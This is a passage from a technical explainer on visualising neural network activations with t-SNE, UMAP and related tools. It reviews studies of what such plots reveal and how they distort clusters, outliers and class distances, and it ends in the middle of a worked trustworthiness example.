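The neighbourhood hit describes the plot, so it can't confirm that the layer itself separates the classes, but the network's accuracy can. The network classified 98.52% of test images correctly, and its class scores are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so that layer must separate the digits almost completely. The plot adds a view of individual images. A few points lay among those of another digit, and Rauber and colleagues suspected that the network had misclassified these images. When they marked the network's actual errors on the plot, several were such outliers.

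They also followed the same images through training and joined each image's successive positions into a trail. On MNIST, the trails spread out from a tangled centre into separate classes, though the project's page at Utrecht University notes that the 4s separate less well than the others. The page recommends training on more 4s, which may help, but the network would have to be retrained to find out.

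### Where errors and altered images fall

A recent example comes from astronomy. Survey telescopes look for supernovae and other short-lived events by subtracting an older image of the sky from a new one. Most of what remains is artefacts, from causes such as a slight misalignment of the two images. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish real events from artefacts in cutouts of 30 by 30 pixels. For real events, they used 51,550 artificial light sources that they had inserted into the images. For artefacts, they used 43,607 of the survey's own detections, a few of which were probably real.

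They used UMAP to project the 64 numbers that the last hidden layer outputs for each cutout. They tried 20 combinations of n_neighbors and min_dist and kept one that spread the points well, though they say that a good spread is not a measure of quality. The plot had a broad region for each class, and most of the misclassified and ambiguous cutouts lay where the two regions met. Within the artefact region, different areas seemed to contain different kinds of artefact, which the training labels had not distinguished. Cutouts from misaligned images, which show a bright spot beside a dark one, gathered in one area, and cutouts with too much light subtracted gathered in another.

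Uncertain cases lie between the classes, as expected. The network's score is a linear function of this layer, so a cutout with a score near the threshold must lie near the dividing plane. Some of the apparent errors may be correct classifications. Every survey detection had the training label "bogus", so a "false positive" could be a real supernova.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also measured the network's uncertainty without the plot, by repeatedly switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its predictions varied. They compared this uncertainty with how clearly each source stood out from the noise. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.549 for correctly recognised events, so the network tended to be less certain about fainter ones. For the two kinds of error, the correlation was close to zero (−0.038 and 0.108), so faintness alone does not explain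 the mistakes.

The grouping of artefacts has no comparable check. It depends on example cutouts, which the team arranged by hand in the published figure, so their positions only roughly match the UMAP projection. The team calls the plot qualitative and suggests concept-based methods such as TCAV as a next step.

Errors also collect at the edges of groups in plots made without UMAP. In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, on the activations of all twelve hidden layers of a digit classifier at once. They used the compressed version as a two-dimensional map. The classifier's errors fell in fringe areas where the activation patterns were less distinct.

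In *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) compared a plot with the predictions of a network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. They took 9,276 test images that the network classified correctly and altered them too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the network would usually misclassify them. They projected the pooled activations of the original and altered images together. Many altered aeroplanes landed between the aeroplane and bird clusters, while many altered cars spread through the truck cluster.

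For every altered image, Steinberg and Munro looked up the class of the nearest unaltered image on the plot and checked whether it matched the network's prediction. The results depended strongly on the method of alteration:

| Projection | One-step change | Repeated small changes | Search for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, all images together | 86% | 99.5% | 35% |
| PCA, all images together | 29% | 41% | 20% |
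| UMAP fitted to the originals, altered images added afterwards | 16% | 14% | 12% |

The low scores in the last column are probably due to images that barely cross the boundary between two classes. In a related plot, aeroplanes altered in this way sat just outside the aeroplane cluster. In the bottom row, UMAP's transform step placed these images little better than chance, even though UMAP had the best average score for each type of alteration when it projected all the images together.

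### One point per class: Summit

A plot of a million images is hard to read, and many questions are about classes. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built an interactive tool that draws each class as one point. They applied it to InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet data set, and made a UMAP plot for each of the network's nine main layers.

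To describe a class, Summit first takes the highest value of every channel in each image. Unlike an average, this doesn't dilute a strong response at a single position. For each image, it then records the strongest channels in descending order until they make up 3% of the image's total. Finally, it counts how many images of the class each channel was recorded for. If channel 12 was recorded for 900 photographs of zebras, the zebra class has the value 900 for channel 12. UMAP receives 1,000 such rows of counts, one per class, and places classes with similar rows near each other.

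Each layer's layout starts from the previous layer's, so users can follow a class through the network. Hohman and colleagues noticed that some classes, such as "horsecart", moved a long way. Its neighbours were machines such as harvesters and snowplows in the early layers, animals such as bison and oxen in the middle layers, and machines again at the end.

Summit also ranks classes by the cosine similarity of their counts, so users can check neighbours without relying on the plot. Hohman and colleagues looked at the channels behind "horsecart" and found some that responded to people, spoked wheels and parts of horses. This supports the idea that the class combines animal and mechanical features, but it doesn't show how much the horsecart score would fall if someone painted out the wheels.

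Another result from Summit, about a yellow-brown fish called the tench, came from a view separate from the UMAP plot. This view draws a class's important channels as a graph and links those that strongly influence one another. In the early layers, the tench graph contained channels for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. For comparison, they looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines, and found no channels for people. This is good evidence that the network associates hands with tench, though they did not test how its answer changes when the hands are removed.

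Points can also stand for neurons. Rauber and colleagues placed neurons close together if they had similar activations across a set of images. In a network that classified images of house numbers, the neurons formed groups, and those in the same group seemed to help distinguish the same classes.

### One point per position: activation atlases

Pooled activations and class counts don't record where in an image a signal was. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) instead used activation vectors from single positions. They ran a million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1, took the vector at one random position in each image (avoiding the edges), and projected the million vectors with UMAP.

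They then laid a grid over the plot and averaged the vectors in every cell. For each average $v$, they generated a synthetic image by starting from an arbitrary picture and changing its pixels step by step until the network's activation $a$ pointed in the direction of $v$. The quantity they maximised was

$$\frac{(a \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n} = (a \cdot v)\cos^n\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A plain dot product can be large just because $a$ is long, and the cosine factor counteracts this. The result is an atlas, a sheet of small synthetic pictures in which neighbours tend to look alike.

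In a middle layer, the atlas had regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit. Sand and water were separate there, and both supported the class "sandbar". In the last layer, a single picture combined them. To find out which classes a cell supports, Carter and colleagues estimated each vector's contribution to the score $z_k$ of class $k$ as

$$a \cdot \nabla_a z_k$$

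and averaged the results within the cell. For the last layer this calculation is straightforward because the class scores are a linear function of the activations. For earlier layers it is an approximation.

Carter and colleagues got the most convincing result by arranging cells according to how much more they contributed to one class than another, using t-SNE only for the vertical position. In a comparison of "great white shark" with "grey whale", one picture on the shark side resembled the stitching on a baseball. The researchers guessed that the network used the same feature for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

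They repeated the test with ten patches for each pair of classes, on 1,000 images each, and also tried patches of random noise to check whether covering part of the picture might be enough to change the answer. The chosen patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two images out of five, or one in two with the best corner and size. This is direct evidence that the network uses these features. But they chose the patches by eye, some promising pictures in the atlas did not yield a patch that worked, and they tested only InceptionV1. The clue also came from an axis based on class scores, which an ordinary UMAP plot does not have.

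The synthetic pictures can mislead because each represents an average of the vectors in a grid cell. If half the vectors represent only fur and half only grass, the picture may show furry grass that was not present at any sampled position. A coarse grid can also average away a rare feature. Carter and colleagues tried clustering the original vectors instead, but found the pictures harder to interpret. They also note that atlases of two layers, or of two slightly different networks, are hard to compare because similar features appear in unrelated places.

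### A graph instead of a plane: TopoAct

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) argue in *TopoAct* that averaging vectors within cells of a plot can introduce errors because the projection may have put dissimilar vectors side by side. Their tool groups the vectors before drawing anything on a plane. They took 300,000 images, 300 from each ImageNet class, and again kept the InceptionV1 vector at one random position per image.

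TopoAct sorts these vectors by length, which reflects the overall strength of the response, and divides the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals. Within each interval, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups vectors that lie close together in the full space. Each group becomes a node in a graph. Because the intervals overlap, a vector can belong to two groups, and TopoAct draws an edge between groups that share a vector. A fork in the graph means that vectors form one group at one strength but split into separate groups at another.

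Rathore and colleagues found a fork in a middle layer, at a node of 381 vectors whose most common classes were rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. One branch led to groups whose synthetic pictures looked like animal legs, and the other to groups whose pictures looked like human faces. When they highlighted the same vectors in UMAP and t-SNE plots of the whole layer, the vectors were widely scattered and no fork was visible.

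Either the projections had failed to show a real structure, or the graph had joined vectors that don't belong together. Rathore and colleagues used PCA to find out which. PCA showed no fork when applied to all 300,000 vectors, but when they applied it to about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region, those from the fork formed clusters distinct from their neighbours. They concluded that the fork was not spurious. The check supports a real difference in the activations, but it uses the same vectors and doesn't test whether "leg" and "face" are the right names. The graph also depends on the choice of intervals and on how close two vectors must be to count as neighbours.

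Forks between labelled classes are easier to verify. In a ResNet trained on ten kinds of small photographs, TopoAct's graph of the last layer had a fork with deer on one branch and horses on the other, while earlier layers had no such clear split. The branches match the class labels, which TopoAct does not use to build the graph.

### One point per heatmap: the horse classifier

A classifier can give the same answer for different reasons, even when the activations are similar. Grouping attribution maps is a way to compare those reasons. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* for classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

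They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method in which the pixels' shares $R_p$ add up to the classifier's output $f(x)$:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) links each heatmap to similar ones and computes eigenvalues from the resulting graph. A large jump between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. A clustering step then assigns the heatmaps to groups without using the t-SNE plot, which is only for display.

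The horse classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises statistics of many small patches, rather than a neural network. SpRAy sorted the horse images into four groups. The heatmaps marked a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and a source tag (a line of text near the edge of the picture) in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. The two tag groups probably reflect one strategy, since the same tag falls on different pixels in the two formats. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of them.

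Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected a neural network trained on the same photographs.

That network had a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of non-square photographs, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue sky. They had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing a problem. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane images whose heatmaps marked the borders, and changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

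Later versions of the method give projections a larger role. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) feeds the coordinates from the spectral analysis into t-SNE or UMAP, and ranks classes by how well their groups separate to show which ones to inspect first. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the horse analysis in an interactive program with a t-SNE map of the attributions. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the method to medical imaging. It groups both the brain scans and their heatmaps to compare groups of similar scans with groups of similar heatmaps.

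## False clusters, exaggerated gaps and hidden outliers in projections

Groups that look tight and widely spaced on a plot may not be far apart in the layer, and a point deep inside a group may not be a typical member. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can produce identical plots for strongly and weakly separated data. Liu and colleagues found close-ups of textures inside a classifier's clusters of deer and trucks.

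### One plot for strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues measure how well separated clusters are with the silhouette score. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score of a data set is the average over all its images. It is close to 1 when clusters are small compared with the gaps between them, close to 0 when there is hardly any separation, and negative when images lie nearer to another cluster than to their own.

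Their first theorem shows that for any data set with a positive silhouette score, there is a second data set whose score is any chosen fraction of the first, however small, and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible plots at every perplexity. A possible plot is any layout where the gradient is zero, so the points stop moving. Data with a silhouette score of 0.01 can therefore lead to a plot with a score of 1.

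The cause is the cancellation mentioned earlier: a constant added to every squared distance drops out of t-SNE's shares. Suppose an image has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, and $\sigma = 1$. The nearer one gets a share of $0.607/(0.607 + 0.135) = 0.82$. With 100 added to both squared distances, the share is

$$\frac{e^{-101/2}}{e^{-101/2} + e^{-104/2}} = \frac{e^{-50}\,e^{-1/2}}{e^{-50}\,(e^{-1/2} + e^{-2})} = 0.82$$

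The factor $e^{-50}$ cancels, as does the corresponding factor for every other $\sigma$, so the search for the right perplexity ends at the same $\sigma$. The later steps use only these shares, so the plot does not change. But the second neighbour, which was twice as far away as the first (2 against 1), is now only 1.5% farther (10.20 against 10.05). If the squared distances were originally 1 within clusters and 4 between two clusters throughout the data, the silhouette score drops from 0.5 to 0.015.

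An easy way to build such data is to give each image its own extra channel, with the value 7.07 for that image and 0 for all others. Any two images then differ by 7.07 in two of these channels, which adds about 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues built an "impostor" of a real data set of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers each. The impostor had far weaker clusters, but the two t-SNE plots were almost impossible to tell apart. It kept the ranking of all the distances, so every cell still had the same neighbours in the same order. A t-SNE plot can therefore show correctly which cells are nearest, while the white space between clusters is a poor guide to how much nearer they are.

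Many people run PCA first. This breaks the exact cancellation, because PCA discards some of the added dimensions, but it doesn't remove the problem. With 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

### Near-identical data, different plots

The plots t-SNE can produce do not depend on the overall scale of the data or on a constant added to all squared distances. One can therefore take any data set, add a huge constant to its squared distances and shrink the result until all distances are close to 1, without changing the possible plots. This means that every plot t-SNE can produce also belongs to some data set whose points are almost equally far apart. For any two such plots with the same number of points, there are two data sets that can lead to them and whose squared distances differ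 by less than 1%, or by less than any smaller percentage. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points, where changes of at most 1% gave strikingly different plots.

Distances between points in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal. For example, a layer might have 2,000 channels and two groups of images whose centres are 20 units apart. If every channel also varies independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 1, this adds about 2 per channel to the squared distance between two images, or 4,000 in all. Two images from the same group are then about 63 units apart, and two from different groups about 66.

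Adding a single point can make t-SNE hide the clusters in high-dimensional data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE correctly separated the two groups. When they added one point at the mean of the other 400, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. A PCA plot still showed both clusters, with the new point between them.

The added point does so much damage because it has no random variation of its own. In the example above, it would be about 46 units from each image, while images in the same group are 63 units apart. It becomes the nearest neighbour of most points, takes a large share of their similarity, and pulls on them more strongly than their own cluster does. This share grows as the perplexity falls and reaches 100% at a perplexity of 1. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE at that setting cannot distinguish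 a data set with no clusters from one with a silhouette score of 0.42. A perplexity of 1 is outside the usual range, but their experiments at ordinary perplexities showed similar damage, including with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

Few collections of photographs will contain an image whose activation is exactly the mean, so this experiment mainly shows how fragile a plot can be. A test on real data needed many more added points. For 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by a language model's vectors, placing 220 artificial points between the clusters halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot.

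### Why an extreme outlier looks ordinary

To measure how far out a point lies, Bergam and colleagues take the width of the empty gap between it and all the other points, and divide it by the largest distance among the others, or by 1 if that distance is smaller than 1. This number, $\alpha$, has no upper limit in the original data, but on a t-SNE plot of many points it can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the data.

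An outlier's shares still sum to one, so its $p_{ij}$ total at least $1/2n$ however remote it is in the original data. Its $q_{ij}$, however, shrink towards zero as it moves away from the other points on the plane. Beyond some distance, the attraction must exceed the repulsion and pull the point back, which limits how far out it can be placed.

A point three plot-widths from everything else would still look like an outlier, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a useful plot. In practice, however, t-SNE seldom showed a value above 0.2, and it sometimes placed outliers among the other points. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, of which 50 were fraudulent and lay apart from the rest in the data. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of them separate. When they added 100 outliers to two clouds of points, however, the outliers dominated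 the PCA layout. In the news articles, 1,100 distant outliers left the t-SNE clusters intact, but a reader of the plot would not notice the outliers.

### The same weaknesses in UMAP

As its worked example showed, UMAP ignores a constant added to the distances themselves. If every distance $d$ grows by $c$, the distance $\rho$ to the nearest neighbour grows by $c$ too, and

$$(d + c) - (\rho + c) = d - \rho$$

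The weights and $\sigma$ depend only on these differences, so the neighbour graph is identical, and two runs differ only through random choices.

A constant added to the squared distances, as in the t-SNE example, does not cancel exactly. The neighbours in the UMAP example, at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2, had weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Adding 100 to the squared distances puts them at 10.05, 10.11 and 10.20, and the weights become 1, 0.44 and 0.14. One would expect a similar plot but not the same one, and Bergam and colleagues found just that when they ran UMAP on the blood cells and their impostor. Their other tests gave a mixed result:

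| Change to the data | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Constant added to all squared distances | Same possible plots | Similar clusters in different positions |
| Equal distances altered by up to 1% | Very different plots | Very different plots |
| One point added at the mean | Clusters disappear | Smaller and more varied effect |
| Several points added between clusters | Clusters break down | Cluster shapes can change a lot |
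| Distant outliers added | Mostly at the edges of clusters | Often deep inside clusters |

UMAP is thus more robust than t-SNE to a single added point but worse at showing outliers. The UMAP column comes from experiments because Bergam and colleagues proved their theorems only for t-SNE.

UMAP can also make clusters appear where clustering the raw activations finds none. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, studied a network that decodes radio signals. A clustering algorithm applied to its raw activations left every sample unclustered. When they ran UMAP first, some settings put every sample into a cluster, but the results changed erratically between layers and settings, so they stopped using UMAP before clustering. They still used it for plots, in which the samples formed a continuous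 band that followed signal quality. UMAP doesn't break up every continuous structure, but clusters that appear only under some settings are poor evidence of separate groups in the layer.

### When ignoring added distance helps

Ignoring the added distance is useful when it is noise. In the example with 2,000 channels, random variation adds about 4,000 to every squared distance, which reduces a clear difference between groups to distances of about 63 within a group and 66 between groups. t-SNE ignores the 4,000 and in effect compares 0 with 400, so the groups separate on the plot. Bergam and colleagues plotted two clouds in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the two clusters on the plot hardly changed. They suggest that this filtering may be a benefit of the same property that exaggerates clusters.

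*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that methods that try to preserve all distances often produce useless plots, because high-dimensional distances are all similar. It describes the focus on nearest neighbours as the main advantage of t-SNE and UMAP. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* supports this with single-cell data. Cell types had a much higher silhouette score on t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original measurements, and a cell's nearest neighbours on the plots predicted its type at least as well. The paper concludes that preserving the original distances may be undesirable.

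The plot can't show whether the higher silhouette score reflects real groups or what Bergam and colleagues would call exaggeration.

The filtering cancels the 4,000 only on average. The true amount varies by roughly 130 from one pair of images to the next, and this variation remains. If the two centres were only 5 units apart, the real difference in squared distance would be 25, and chance would largely decide which images were nearest neighbours. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) describes the same problem for UMAP, whose rescaling magnifies whatever variation is left once all distances are nearly equal, whether that variation is real structure or noise.

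### Texture photographs in a classifier's clusters

Liu and colleagues showed that an image classifier's projection can hide images of a kind the classifier was never trained on. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as deer, truck and automobile. They ran the network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and 1,000 out-of-distribution images, taken from a data set of textures that belong to none of the ten classes. The network gave 512 numbers per image, which they projected with t-SNE at a perplexity of 100.

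The plot placed some of the textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles, even though the textures and the CIFAR-10 images came from different sources. Without labels, a reader would take these textures for ordinary members of the clusters. Liu and colleagues examined them in all 512 dimensions and found that they resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, so their cluster membership was much less certain than the plot suggested.

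To explain this, they studied where t-SNE would place one additional image. As an earlier section described, they freeze the existing points and let only the new one move. Written out for t-SNE, the position of an image with activation $x$ is

$$f(x) = \arg\min_{y}\left[-2\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)\,\log\frac{1}{1 + \lVert y_i - y\rVert^2} + \log Z(y)\right]$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the new image's similarity to image $i$ and $Z(y)$ is the sum of the unnormalised similarities on the plane, including those of the new point. Liu and colleagues call $f$ the leave-one-out map.

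They tried it on 500 points from two overlapping clouds with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$. They moved a new point in a straight line from one centre to the other,

$$x(t) = t\,c_1 + (1-t)\,c_2$$

and watched its position on the plot. A faithful map would carry it smoothly across. At $t = 0.47$ the point was still with one cluster, and at $t = 0.48$ it had jumped to the other. Near the halfway mark, the loss has two separate low points, one at each cluster, and a tiny change in $x$ decides which is lower.

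Liu and colleagues also derived the jump mathematically for two equal groups that are far apart on the plot. Put the origin midway between them, let $\theta$ be the vector from there to the first group, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much more similar the new image is to the first group than to the second. Leaving out constant factors, the force on a new point at $y$ near the origin is

$$y_{\parallel} - y_{\perp} + \varepsilon\,\theta$$

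where $y_{\parallel}$ is the part of $y$ along the line joining the groups and $y_{\perp}$ the part across it. The minus sign pulls the point back onto the line, but the first term pushes it along the line, away from the midpoint. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the point could balance at the origin like a ball on a saddle. Any slight preference tips it towards one group. An image that is almost evenly split between two classes therefore has no stable place halfway between their clusters, and the empty gap doesn't mean that no such images exist.

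The spurious pieces that appear at low perplexities come from a different kind of jump. At these perplexities, the loss has many shallow local minima scattered over the plane, and points get stuck in them.

### Scores for unreliable points

Liu and colleagues turned each kind of jump into a score. The perturbation score tests whether a moderate change to an image's activation would send its point to another part of the plot. It moves the activation $x_i$ a distance $\lambda$ along each of the data's first three principal directions, both forwards and backwards, and records the largest displacement:

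$$\max_{e \,\in\, \{\pm e_1, \pm e_2, \pm e_3\}} \lVert f_i(x_i + \lambda e) - y_i\rVert$$

Here $f_i$ is the map for image $i$ with all other points frozen. The user chooses $\lambda$. On the CIFAR-10 features, the same points had high scores with $\lambda$ set to 1, 2 or 3.

The singularity score measures sensitivity to an extremely small change. It uses $H_i$, the 2 × 2 matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the point's position, which describes how steeply the loss rises around it. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, the smallest eigenvalue of $H_i$ is close to zero and a slight push can move the point a long way, so the score is

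$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(H_i)}$$

High singularity scores scattered across a plot suggest that the perplexity is too low. As the perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off, and Liu and colleagues recommend a value around the bend. On simulated data with eight clusters, the Davies–Bouldin index fell from 0.60 to 0.30 as this fragmentation decreased. Lower values mean tighter and better separated clusters on the plot, which is an improvement here because the data really had eight clusters. If a layer's structure is unknown, a tidier plot is only weak evidence that the projection is more accurate.

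The perturbation score was fairly good at picking out the misplaced textures, with an average AUROC of 0.75 across the three clusters examined. A randomly chosen texture therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two standard methods for finding unusual data, kernel PCA and a one-class support vector machine, averaged 0.698 and 0.410. Liu and colleagues fitted both to the mixed set, including the textures, because the perturbation score has no separate training step. These methods usually learn from normal data alone, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with a clean training set.

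The perturbation scores also correlated with the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. The correlations in the three clusters were 0.49, 0.58 and 0.64. Anyone who has the classifier can compute the entropy without a projection and colour the points by it. The perturbation score is more useful when only the activations are available.

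It is also slow. The exact version took 35 seconds per point on a laptop for a plot of 5,000 images, or about two days for the whole set. Using approximations and computing it only for points at the edges of clusters reduced the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 40 minutes in total. Singularity scores for all 5,000 images took 16 seconds. Liu and colleagues add that their scores may miss distortions with other causes, such as the starting layout, and that the leave-one-out map still lacks a rigorous mathematical foundation.

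### Where a plot hides the classifier's doubt

Xu, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, had already noticed that t-SNE plots can make a classifier look more certain than it is. They plotted 10,000 images held out from a digit classifier's training and shaded each point by the entropy of the classifier's prediction. In the t-SNE plots, uncertain predictions were mixed with confident ones throughout, although a reader would expect the uncertain ones at the edges of the clusters.

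They found a clearer case in a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 94% accuracy. For 38 images, the network's output was ambiguous between "bird" and "plane". t-SNE placed these images in such a small area that the points covered one another, and the transition between the two classes was barely visible. Ambiguous images are often the ones an analyst most wants to find.

Xu and colleagues proposed an alternative called DarkSight, which plots the classifier's predictions. It gives each image $i$ a position $y_i$ on the plane and trains a second, very simple classifier that sees only this position. It adjusts the positions and the simple classifier together until the simple classifier's probabilities $P_S$ match the original network's probabilities $P_T$:

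$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(\cdot|x_i),\,P_S(\cdot|y_i)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_S(\cdot|y_i),\,P_T(\cdot|x_i)\big)\Big]$$

On CIFAR-10, the simple classifier matched the network's decision on 99.7% of images, so two coordinates were enough to reproduce nearly all of the decisions. The 38 images now lay along a curve from the plane cluster to the bird cluster, ordered by how far the probability had shifted from plane to bird. In the digit plot, confidence fell from the centre of each cluster outwards.

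In DarkSight, an image's best position depends only on its class probabilities, so two photographs that get the same prediction for different reasons belong in the same place. The plot can therefore show what the classifier is unsure about, but not what a hidden layer encodes. Xu and colleagues also chose the criteria for the comparison themselves. On one of them, whether close neighbours on the plot have similar predictions, t-SNE applied to the class probabilities did better than DarkSight for small neighbourhoods.

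Some projections do show where a classifier is uncertain. In the UMAP plot of astronomical cutouts described in the previous section, most ambiguous cases lay on the border between the two classes. That network had only two classes and a broad zone where they met. Doubtful images may collect at a border, but a point far from any border isn't necessarily a confident prediction.

### Classes at equal distances

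Many readers also use neighbouring clusters to infer which classes the layer represents as similar, for example cats and dogs if they lie next to each other and far from trucks. Xu and colleagues found that adjacent clusters in t-SNE plots were more often classes that the network confuses, but not always. The geometry of the last hidden layer in a thoroughly trained classifier is another reason to be cautious about this inference.

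Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven image data sets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In this late phase, the last hidden layer approached a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

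- The activations of all training images in a class converged on the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and formed equal angles with one another.
- The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's decision became the same as choosing the class with the nearest average.

For $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the widest separation possible if all angles are equal. With the averages scaled to length 1, the distance between any two is

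$$\lVert \mu_j - \mu_k\rVert = \sqrt{2 + \frac{2}{C-1}}$$

For ten classes, the angle is 96 degrees and the distance is 1.49. Both are the same for cat and dog as for cat and truck.

Fully collapsed classes are all equally far from one another, but a plane can hold at most three points arranged this way, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point equally far from all three corners has to be at the centre, where it is closer to the corners than they are to each other. The most even arrangement of four points is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that $C$ collapsed classes span $C-1$ dimensions, so ten classes need nine. It follows from the geometry that any projection method that plots more than three fully collapsed classes in a plane must make some pairs look closer than others, even though no pair is closer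 in the layer.

The averages of collapsed classes are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues found that changes of 1% can produce completely different t-SNE plots in this situation. This implies that the arrangement of classes in a plot with one point per class would depend on tiny remaining differences, the starting layout and the random seed.

How much of this applies to a given plot depends on how far the collapse has gone. Papyan and colleagues measured it on training images, with equal numbers per class and without the usual random cropping and flipping. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurement on test images and found that a ResNet-18's activations on CIFAR-10 collapsed for training images but not for test images. They found only preliminary signs of a similar process in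 earlier layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* also cites theoretical work in which the fully symmetric arrangement is no longer the best solution once training favours activations that occupy few dimensions.

Most projections use test images, whose remaining variation within each class can carry real information about similarity. A test photograph of a cat that looks somewhat like a dog may lie away from the cat average, towards the dogs, and enough such photographs could draw the two clusters together on the plot. The neighbouring clusters would then reflect a real tendency of the network, whereas the same arrangement of its training images could be an accident of the layout.

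## Checking a projection, and the dispute over its use

Every plot distorts some distances, so an analyst must check whether the distortion affects the claim they want to make. Quality measures compare the plot with the original activations, and simple controls show how much structure would appear without any learning. Biologists who plot cells this way have also argued over whether such plots are worth making.

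### Four measures and a five-image example

A plot can place images close together that are far apart in the layer's activation space (false neighbours), or separate images that are close in that space (missing neighbours).

The simplest measure is neighbour overlap. For each image, one lists the $k$ nearest images in the layer and the $k$ nearest on the plot, and works out what share of the first list is also on the second. The score is the average over all images. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives it alongside trustworthiness and continuity, which also take account of how serious each mistake is. With $n$ images, trustworthiness is

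$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j \in F_k(i)} (r_{ij} - k)$$

where $F_k(i)$ is the set of image $i$'s false neighbours and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of image $j$ among $i$'s neighbours in the layer, with 1 for the nearest. If the 50th nearest image in the layer turns up among the ten nearest on the plot, it adds 40 to the sum. Continuity uses the same formula with missing neighbours and their ranks on the plot. The factor in front keeps both scores between 0 and 1.

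Suppose a layer has two channels and a crude projection shows only the first, so that the "plot" is a line. Five images have the activations A (0, 0), B (2, 0), C (5, 0), D (9, 0) and E (0.5, 6). E is unlike the others in the second channel, but on the line it lands between A and B. For $k = 1$:

| Image | Nearest in the layer | Nearest on the line | Layer rank of the false neighbour | Line rank of the missing neighbour |
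|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | E | 3 | 2 |
| B | A | E | 3 | 2 |
| C | B | B | none | none |
| D | C | C | none | none |
| E | A | A | none | none |

Three of the five images keep their nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 0.6. The factor in front of the sum is 1/15, which gives

$$T(1) = 1 - \frac{2 + 2}{15} = 0.73, \qquad \text{continuity} = 1 - \frac{1 + 1}{15} = 0.87$$

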